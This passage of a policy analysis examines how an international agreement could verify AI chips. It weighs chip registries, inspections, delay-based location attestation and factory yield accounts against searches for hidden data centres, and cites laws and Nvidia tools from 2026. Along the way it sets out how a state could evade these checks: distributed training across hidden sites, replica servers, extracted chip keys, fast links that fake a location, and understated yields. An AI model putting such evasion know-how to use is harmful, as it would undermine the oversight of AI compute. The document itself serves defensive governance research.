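Civilian use makes chips harder to police. The civilian nuclear industry has relatively few sites and a small number of specialised companies, while AI chips are used by cloud providers, universities, banks and many other organisations. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, provided that the rules cover only very large-scale AI work in data centres. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker's estimate dates from 2023, before much of the recent construction, so it may now be too low. Civilian use also makes evidence harder to interpret. Unlike a secret enrichment plant, which has hardly any innocent explanation, a building full of servers could have many ordinary uses. Inspectors might have to go inside to learn whether it contains AI chips.

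Chips also give off no radiation. This may be the most important disadvantage, because environmental sampling lets the IAEA turn a suspicion into evidence. A few particles of uranium can show that someone handled the material at a site, even if it is no longer there. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A working data centre gives off heat and draws power, but once the owner removes the chips, only the building and its cooling equipment remain.

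The United States and China, the countries that matter most for a chip agreement, are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA checks only selected facilities there, under voluntary arrangements. Neither has ever accepted a full international count of its nuclear material. The US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties are in some ways a better precedent. The later ones covered countable objects, some with serial numbers, and both sides exchanged lists of locations and allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty. But inspectors visited only declared sites, and each side relied on its own satellites and spies to find anything else. China joined none of these treaties.

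Chips have their clearest advantage over nuclear material at the point of production. Many countries have uranium deposits, and the IAEA's standard agreements don't require full accounts at the mines. But the most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, so a verifier could in principle start counting them there, before anyone could hide any.

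## The argument for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres

The small number of chip factories is one of three reasons Scher and Thiergart give for concentrating on chips. The reasons appear under the heading "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers" in an appendix to their 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. The evader they have in mind is a wealthy state that strongly wants to cheat.

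The first argument for tracking chips is that the sites worth worrying about may be too small to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 MW, so such a cluster would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run split across 20 sites, each of which they think a state could probably hide.

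Their second reason is that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. A rule covering every site above 5 MW would include hundreds or thousands of data centres, some running classified government networks. Inspectors would end up looking for AI chips anyway, so it may be simpler to monitor the chips from the start.

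The last reason is the supply chain, in which Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter.

### Training one model at many sites

Small sites are a threat to an agreement on large training runs only if they can work together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. DiLoCo, a low-communication method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for a while:

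1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites report how much their copies' weights have changed, and the system averages the changes.
4. It uses this average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result.

With *M* sites, the average in the third step is (1/*M*) × Σ(new weights at site *m* − old weights). The sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of every step, and they can compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used rounds of 30 steps and compressed each exchange about 146-fold, together cutting traffic roughly 4,400-fold.

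They trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links, and participants could join and leave as they liked. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, however, so a model that only matches it is still far behind the frontier.

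In a more controlled comparison from Google, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that trained separately and synchronised only loosely. Models of up to 9 billion parameters performed as well as conventionally trained ones, and training them took about a hundredth of the bandwidth. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method has also been used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

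A standard rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text. These runs are small by that estimate. The table includes INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 112 H100s spread over several continents.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
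| Google's largest test model in the comparison | 9 billion | 141 billion | 8 × 10^21 | 0.08% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |

The compute used in the largest decentralised training run grew eightfold in about 16 months, from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. At that pace, such a run would reach 10^25 operations in early 2028. However, two runs are weak evidence of a trend. Both also relied on pooled contributions, and a state could spend far more.

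The 20-site scenario is also easier than what these projects attempted, because a state could join a few fairly large sites with fast private cables, much as AI companies already do. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, although neither company has said how far apart these were. So frontier training across sites already works with good connections, but nobody has shown that it works over slow ones.

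### What the split costs

Scher and Thiergart only assumed the 30% extra cost in their example. A later simulation study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), gives a better estimate. Rahman assumes much harsher conditions, in which no site has more than 16 H100e and the sites communicate at household internet speeds. A run of 10^25 operations then costs about three times as much as in a single cluster.

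Most of the loss comes from having many copies of the model, which drift apart between exchanges. In Rahman's model, the split wastes less than a fifth of the computation when links are faster and sites are fewer. Tiny sites lose more because they have too little memory for a large model, but this should hardly affect a site with 5,000 chips. A loss of 30% therefore looks like a reasonable guess for 20 well-connected sites of that size.

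The simulation still extrapolates a long way. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger. Rahman also works at MIRI and thanks Scher for extensive feedback, so the simulation isn't an independent check on the original argument.

An evader who spreads chips across several sites needs more of them to finish a run on the same schedule. In the earlier example, 50,000 hidden H100s in one cluster would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. If splitting the run made it take 30% longer, it would last 75 days, and if it took three times as long, 174 days. To still finish in 58 days, the evader would need another 15,000 chips in the first case or 100,000 in the second. Splitting the run makes the sites harder to find but increases the number of chips the evader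 must hide, which is why Rahman considers a chip registry especially effective against this kind of evasion.

The penalty also grows with the size of the run. With the limit of 16 H100e per site, Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for 10^26, more than a hundred times as much for ten times the computation. The model from the larger run would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in a single cluster. A low reporting threshold for sites would therefore make the largest hidden runs very expensive, but it would be less of an obstacle to the 10^25 runs that Anthropic now wants regulators to cover.

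### Hiding all of the sites

Scher and Thiergart consider whether a state could hide a site with 5,000 chips. But an evader with 20 such sites has to hide all of them, which is much harder. If a search has a 1% chance of finding each site, and the chances are independent, it has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20. At 3.4% per site, that chance reaches 50%, which is enough to deter an evader whose possible gain and loss are equal.

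The effect is stronger for a larger project. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China would fill 132 sites of this size. A search with a 1% chance of finding each site would have a 73% chance of finding at least one. More sites also mean more builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk, and Rahman adds that the risk of discovery grows the longer a run lasts.

This reasoning also has weaknesses. The chances of finding each site are probably not independent, because a disguise that works at one site may work at all of them. A search also has to distinguish the hidden sites from many innocent ones of similar size, and Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run. Closing that site might not stop the training either. Douillard and colleagues designed their system so that when one group of chips fails, the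 others keep working. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight loosely connected groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional setup.

Newer hardware has mostly made each site harder to spot. By Rahman's figures, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips does the work of about 164 H100s, so 5,000 H100e now fit into some 30 racks. Each rack draws 120 kW and needs liquid cooling, which Scher and Thiergart recognised as a possible sign of such a site. They expected some powerful chips to remain air-cooled, and so far they have been right, since Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in air-cooled servers of eight. They also thought a state could disguise the difference in cooling equipment fairly easily, but they don't test this.

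### Data centres without AI chips

The 80% figure is probably out of date. AI companies have built a great deal since 2024, and Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs already drew well over 100 MW and might need 5 GW or more by 2030. But inspectors care about the number of sites without AI chips, which can stay high even as AI's share of the power rises. If there were 1,000 ordinary data centres of 10 MW each and ten AI data centres of 1 GW each, AI would use half of the power, but 99% of the sites would have no AI chips.

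Chip accounting lets inspectors skip ordinary data centres only to the extent that they already trust the count. If the count may be incomplete, they can't ignore a building that the registry doesn't list, because the missing chips could be there.

Chip accounting doesn't keep inspectors out of sensitive places either. In the version that Scher and Thiergart think could start immediately, inspectors go into data centres to count chips and install cameras. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist telling a rival where all their chips are if they regard those chips as crucial to their military power. A government could avoid inspections of classified networks that use no AI chips, but military AI sites would remain a problem under either approach.

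### A narrow supply chain

The point about production has held up best. Harack and colleagues (2025) note that the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for cutting-edge chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum chip output from its floor area and the number of these machines it has. Data centres have no comparable bottleneck, since any country with electricity and a construction industry can put up a suitable building.

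But a treaty would need to cover more than the leading supplier. The Huawei 910C, a Chinese AI chip, does about 60% as much arithmetic as an H100, according to the specifications in Rahman's study. An evader can make up for slower chips by using more of them, and Douillard and colleagues found that one training run can combine different types of chip without making the model worse. An undeclared factory could therefore matter even if its chips were a generation behind.

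Harack and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make an account based on known chips misleading. They add that money and skilled people are limited, so the more a country puts into its declared chip industry, the less it has left for a secret one. This might help an analyst estimate how large the error could be, though only roughly.

Monitoring factories also doesn't cover chips that left before monitoring began. Wasil and colleagues note the same problem with tracking devices built into new chips, and suggest retrofitting older hardware or gradually phasing it out.

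### "If they have the chips to begin with"

Scher and Thiergart write that a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". That condition matters because if small sites are easy to hide, hidden capacity is large, and by the formula for the largest hidden project, the covert stock of chips must limit the project's size. But that stock could still be large. An evader with 100,000 uncounted H100s and 20 good hiding places has escaped both the chip count and the search for data centres, even though chips are the better thing to count.

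The argument is fairly persuasive about where to put effort, but it doesn't establish that the effort would succeed. For that, a verifier needs evidence about how many chips escape the count through smuggling, hoarding or secret production. Rahman writes that using untracked chips would take large-scale smuggling or fabrication, as though this would be hard to do. If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, smuggling on that scale has already happened, although under export controls instead of a treaty with inspectors in both countries.

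Some sceptics doubt that tracking could work at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the strongest version of this view to Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. The paper also concedes that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if training across sites keeps scaling up.

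According to Kryś and colleagues, low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number needed, which suggests that chip counts would hold up better than searches in that case. They still expect the companies with the most chips to lead and export controls to stay relevant. Mueller's objection would become much stronger if ordinary computers could replace AI chips at a tolerable cost, because a verifier would then have far too many machines to count.

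### A supporting role for searches

Scher and Thiergart's conclusion is less blunt than the appendix's heading. They recommend that agreements monitor both data-centre construction and AI chips from production onward. They expect monitoring chips to be more reliable, but allow that monitoring data centres may be enough in less adversarial settings, such as domestic regulation.

MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, also recommends tracking "primarily" chips, on the grounds that many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. It warns that watching only the large data centres would encourage cheaters to use many small ones, but it doesn't repeat the claim that a state could hide 5,000 chips. Leaving that claim out probably makes the argument safer, since it then doesn't depend on how good a search could become.

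Harack and colleagues, including Scher, make the pessimistic assumption that training across sites loses very little efficiency, and conclude that rules have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. In their scheme, states declare their facilities, and verifiers use satellites, intelligence and electricity data to help find any that were left out. They think even coarse power data could help reveal an undisclosed site, but a detailed map of the grid would be a military secret. So they suggest comparing one side's records with the other's estimates inside a secure computing system that shows neither side the other's data. This might still leak information, because a verifier could choose questions whose answers revealed more than the host intended.

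Wasil and colleagues give facility detection a larger role. They treat undeclared data centres as one of the two main violations to look for, and include satellite imagery and energy monitoring among ten methods meant to cover each other's gaps. They accept that evaders could spread their chips over smaller sites and that rough energy figures may reveal only large violations. But they class chip tracking as a long-term goal because it needs further research and the agreement of the countries that make the hardware. By contrast, governments can already study satellite images of a rival without anyone's permission.

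## Registering, inspecting and locating chips

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported that once an AI chip had been exported, nobody could reliably find out where it was or who owned it. Tracking has since become more practical. Nvidia now offers software that can check a chip's location, and Congress may soon require something similar. But a chip registry would still consist largely of ordinary paperwork, which inspectors would have to compare with the chips themselves.

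### A chip's recorded life

An AI chip leaves the factory with a serial number, and recent models also contain a unique cryptographic key. Anyone can copy a serial number, but the key is meant to stay inside the chip. The chip signs messages with the key, so another device can't easily impersonate it. A registry would store the serial number and whatever it needs to check the signatures, and add an entry whenever the chip's owner, location or condition changed.

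| Event | Evidence for the entry | How the entry can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, key, factory output records | The factory leaves chips off the list |
| Sale and export | Invoice, licence, customs and shipping papers | Someone forges the papers, or the buyer is a front company |
| Installation | Delivery log, rack map, first signed reply from the chip | The owner logs the delivery but sends the chips elsewhere |
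| Transfer | Matching reports from the old and new owners | Neither owner reports the resale |
| Repair | Return papers, serial number of the replacement | The replacement goes into service unregistered |
| Failure | Test results and the dead chip | The owner reports a working chip as dead |
| Destruction | An inspector watches it | The owner destroys a different chip |

The paperwork is weakest on resale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), an assessment for the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some buyers deal with Nvidia directly, while others go through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant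 to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through the documents, but they rate this as a weak check because people can forge documents and hide behind front companies.

The US export-control agency, BIS, has no such registry. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received in total, but the buyer may not still have them all. Most owners don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS either, though data centres with a pre-approved status must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. Otherwise, each seller could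 assume that the next owner will report.

A less obvious weakness is that owners could falsely report chips as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with two million such chips would replace 9,000 a year, nearly three times the 3,300 H100s that might be enough for a dangerous training run two years from now. An owner could report double the true number of failures and still be below 1%, a rate that a hot server room or a bad batch might explain. The study doesn't help much in detecting the excess because it is based on only about five replacements a year. A registry should therefore keep a chip's entry open until the verifier has the dead chip.

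### Serial numbers, seals and cameras

In an on-site inspection, inspectors compare serial numbers in the racks with the registry. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro got past this check with non-working replica servers that carried the right labels, after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering. Better still, inspectors could use the serial numbers as a first screen, then switch on some of the chips and have them sign a message with their keys. This takes longer but would expose any replica that lacks the key.

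Seals could reduce the need for repeat visits. If an inspector seals a rack and finds the seal intact a year later, the chips inside are probably the same ones. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, the owner would have to open a 72-chip rack about once every three years just to replace failed chips. Technicians also need to reach cables, power supplies and cooling parts, so seals would work best on the boards or trays that hold the chips, if the design allows it.

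Cameras can monitor a server hall between visits. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live feed. They suggest using cameras that sign their footage and placing each one in view of at least one other, so that a second camera would record any tampering. Where fixed cameras aren't feasible, staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code.

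Owners could also send their chips to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than checking locations electronically. Neither assessment has been tested in practice, because nobody has yet used the method for export controls.

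### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of the registered chips instead of every one. Suppose a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is in its place is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* such chips are all in place is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check enough chips to bring this down to 5%, which takes about 3/*f* checks. If 1% of the chips are missing, that is about 300 checks.

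The number of checks depends on the missing share and hardly at all on the size of the registry. But 1% of a large registry is a lot of chips. For a country with two million H100s, the thresholds from the earlier examples work out as follows:

| Missing chips | Share of the registry | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,300 | 0.165% | 1,800 |
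| 830 | 0.04% | 7,200 |

Even the number of checks in the last row looks manageable, because it is below the 9,000 chips the country would be replacing each year anyway. This is an advantage over searching for ever smaller buildings.

The rule assumes that inspectors choose chips from the whole registry. In practice, they will want to save on travel by visiting a few sites and checking many chips at each. Suppose a country has 50 sites of equal size and one is empty, so 2% of the country's registered chips are missing. Three hundred checks spread at random over the registry would almost certainly reveal this. If inspectors instead visit ten sites and check 30 chips at each, they have only a 20% chance of visiting the empty one.

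It also assumes that the owner can't borrow chips from another site after learning which ones the inspectors want to see. Short notice, simultaneous inspections and having each chip sign with its own key all help prevent this.

A more basic assumption is that inspectors recognise a missing chip when they check one. If they do so only half the time, they need 600 checks instead of 300. If every missing chip has a replica that passes inspection, no number of checks will be enough, and the money is better spent on a more reliable test.

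Honest mistakes can also look like cheating. If 1% of the records contain errors, 300 checks would turn up about three discrepancies even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would have to trace the chip behind each discrepancy before drawing any conclusion, and confirming the owner's explanation might take weeks.

Sampling from the registry can't reveal unregistered chips. Inspectors can partly make up for this by choosing racks at random and checking whether the chips in them are registered. That would expose a hall of unregistered chips at a declared site, provided inspectors may enter every room, but it wouldn't help them find chips at a site they don't know exists.

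### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location attestation can check far more chips than inspectors can visit. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for up to about 100 km of distance. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

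A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes delay as one-sided evidence, since whoever controls the host machine can hold a reply back but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip that takes 100 milliseconds to answer could be on another continent or behind a slow router in the next room. The verifier therefore needs honest servers close to where the chips are supposed to be. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, which is much more than 1,000 km away, but a 30-millisecond reply would not.

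Several servers together can locate a chip more precisely. Suppose two servers are 900 km apart, and a chip answers one in 4 milliseconds and the other in 6. The chip has to be within 400 km of the first and 600 km of the second, which leaves an area about 100 km wide and 425 km long.

These are outer limits. Real cables take detours and routers add delays, so the chip is usually closer than the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to estimate the chip's most likely location from each landmark's past measurements. This is more precise but easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an evader with unusually fast connections could make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't. The estimate assumes ordinary internet delays, and these connections are faster. Even the outer limit isn't quite absolute, because radio signals travel through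 air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A very cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply.

CSET puts location accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, which is often what matters for export controls, though it might not distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia. It can't show which building a chip is in, so a treaty verifier who wants to know whether 5,000 chips have moved from a declared site to a warehouse in the same city would have to send someone to check.

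The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers.

### Stolen keys, older chips and silence

The measured delay shows how far away the key is, so if someone extracts the key from a chip, a decoy at the declared site can answer the server while the chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its current key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Extracting keys might not be worth the trouble for a smuggler moving a few hundred chips, but it might be for a state with good laboratories. The state would presumably have to repeat the work for every chip it moved.

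Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. In their test, parts of a chip race to read and increase a shared counter, and these differences affect the order in which they reach it. The server changes the conditions of the race each time, so old answers can't be reused. They tried this on 24 Nvidia H200s and matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, or 100% when they used the better of two runs.

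The result is promising, but the test was very small, and Tee and Happel say they still need to check whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or move. Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an evader who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide another 2,900 km of distance. The fingerprint could still confirm a chip's identity during an inspection, where the timing problem doesn't matter.

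Older chips are also harder to check remotely. Researchers have built a rudimentary version of delay-based checking for the H100, but Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's own version would appear first on Blackwell chips. Scher and Thiergart think the H100's protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware is probably not secure enough, in which case reliable checks might need new chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a regime relying on chips' built-in security features may have to replace insecure chips. Until older chips are replaced, inspectors would have to check them in person. Scher and Thiergart also note that a secure processor good enough to be fully trusted with a chip's location would make location checks largely unnecessary, because it could enforce the rules on the chip directly.

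A chip can respond only when it is running and connected, so the method can't track it during shipping or storage. If a chip at a data centre stops responding, the cause might be a failure, a repair, a network fault or a diversion. Some owners, such as armed forces, will also refuse to connect their chips to outside servers. If 1% of two million chips were offline at any time for innocent reasons, the verifier would have 20,000 unresponsive chips to explain.

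A workable rule would give the owner a deadline, after which a silent chip counts as missing until an inspector sees it. The verifier could then sample from the silent chips, where diverted chips would be far more common than in the registry as a whole. If 3,300 of 20,000 silent chips had been diverted, or 16.5%, about 18 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one. Used this way, location attestation makes inspections much more efficient but can't replace them. CSET similarly favours centrally run delay checks, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads.

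### Laws and products in December 2026

No US law yet requires location verification for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not publicly backed the measures before. Negotiators could release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill.

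The Act's effect would depend on how the government applies it. As drafted, it would accept companies' own statements as an alternative to inspections or signals from the chips. Relying on those statements would add little to the existing paperwork. Newsroom America describes the signal option as the toughest, since a chip would have to report its location when it comes online. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods first, after which BIS could mandate the best ones.

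The BIS rule of November 2026 on renting out chips accounts for operators who spread chips over several buildings, although it doesn't use location attestation. Morrison Foerster explain that the computing threshold applies to linked data centres taken together, and that a data centre may also need a licence if it changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS will struggle to enforce the rule, as Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and reliant on outdated technology.

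Nvidia has gone further than the law requires. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool for export compliance. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

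That is a useful trial, but 100,000 chips is a small fraction of the millions in use, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. So far, the tool has mostly covered customers who chose to install it, and they are presumably the least likely to be hiding anything. Nvidia also made the announcement under political pressure. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

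The semiconductor industry's main objection, that chip tracking might not be feasible, is harder to defend now that Nvidia, its largest company, is making tracking compulsory for some customers. Complaints about cost and delay are more persuasive. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licence rules were delaying customers who had already passed screening. He was still willing to adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval.

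China objects to the controls themselves, and in July its government denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). This opposition matters for any later treaty, because the two countries would have to agree on who runs the landmark servers. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest at the chip companies. China would be unlikely to accept that for its own data centres, and the United States would be unlikely to let a Chinese agency choose the operator for American ones. The two countries would need servers they both trust, and Chinese-made chips would have to respond to those servers too.

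## Counting chips at the factory, and factories outside the count

A chip that never enters the registry has no recorded location to check, so verifiers would like to start counting in the factories. An AI chip's parts pass through several plants before they reach a data centre, so an inspector can compare what one plant shipped with what the next one received.

### From lithography machines to servers

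| Stage | Main companies in 2026 | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines, spare parts, service visits |
| Logic wafers (processors) | TSMC | Wafers started, dies that pass or fail testing |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory wafers, finished stacks, rejects |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Dies and stacks used, finished chips, failed packages |
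| Server assembly | Foxconn, Dell, Super Micro and others | Serial numbers received and installed |

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers, discs 30 cm across. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), one such machine costs $350 million and travels in 13 truck-sized containers. Buyers need ASML's help to keep the machines running, so the company's service records could show where each one is.

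A finished wafer holds dozens of dies, the rectangles of silicon that become processors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors. They think only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips.

HBM consists of stacked memory dies. Packaging plants mount the stacks beside the processor dies on a shared base. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. Packaging is probably the best single place to count, because separate parts go in and a working AI chip comes out. Server assembly is much less concentrated, but by then each chip has its own serial number.

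### Balancing wafers against chips

The basic production account is simple:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. The good dies and the verified scrap should add up to all the dies on the wafers. Memory sets a separate limit, because the number of finished chips can't exceed the number of HBM stacks divided by the number each chip uses.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT makes a useful example. According to Epoch AI, it has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each and room for four HBM stacks. A wafer has space for about 143 such dies. If defects are scattered at random, yield falls exponentially with the area of the die:

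yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area)

Epoch AI considers a phone chip of 137 mm² with an assumed yield of 70%. That implies about 0.0026 defects per mm², and therefore a yield of about 35% for a 400 mm² die. Here is the account for 10,000 wafers, using Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of packages work:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 1,430,000 |
| Good dies | 500,000 |
| Rejected dies | 930,000 |
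| Packages, with two dies each | 250,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 1,000,000 |
| Finished chips | 200,000 |

The weak point is the yield, which inspectors would normally learn from the operator. If the operator reports 35% but achieves 40%, about 71,500 good dies go unreported, enough for 28,600 finished chips. Inspectors can catch this by taking custody of the scrap, since the operator would have to hand over 930,000 rejects but would have only 858,000. They could also retest some of the rejects. The HBM count is an independent check, because the hidden chips would need another 143,000 stacks.

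False yield figures are most useful to a cheater while a factory's yield is still low. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E (a recent type of HBM) made by the Chinese company CXMT works, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. A plant that reports a yield of 25% when the true figure is 30% hides a sixth of its working output. If the true yield were 75%, understating it by five points would hide only a fifteenth.

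Epoch AI has done a similar calculation for Huawei from the outside. It estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before US export controls on HBM took effect, and that 80% went to Huawei. At a packaging yield of 80%, about 8.3 million of those stacks would end up in working chips. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 accounts for 6.1 million, which leaves enough for about 280,000 Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. At a 90% yield, there would be enough for 410,000. An outsider using this method can get the order of magnitude right and still be off by more than 100,000 chips.

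A small percentage discrepancy in an industry-wide count could also conceal enough chips for a covert project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so an unexplained difference of 3% would be about 600,000 chips. If these were as fast as H100s, they would be 20 times the 30,000 needed for the earlier example of a 10^26-operation training run.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 production at 23 million H100e, and the same 3% of that would be 690,000 H100e. Keeping the gap below 30,000 would require Nvidia's accounts to balance to within 0.13%. That may be possible for finished chips with serial numbers, but it is much less plausible if inspectors let operators explain missing dies as ordinary yield loss.

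### Factory monitoring in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. Monitoring would run from the plants that make HBM and processor dies, through packaging, testing and assembly, to the chips' arrival in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

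The draft leaves the exact methods to an annex. In a later post, MIRI suggests that inspectors could install video cameras and make spot checks, counting components at different stages and comparing the counts with the expected numbers. They would also make sure that the factory disposed of defective parts properly. The draft treats broken chips that have already left the factory as working until the coalition certifies their destruction, and it bans unauthorised salvage of their components. Applying the same rule to rejected dies and HBM stacks would make false yield reports much harder to exploit.

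Members could normally sell each other chips, but sales of manufacturing equipment would need approval from both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips last a few years, while a country could build up a chip industry as a member, then leave the agreement and keep producing. The coalition could also cap annual production.

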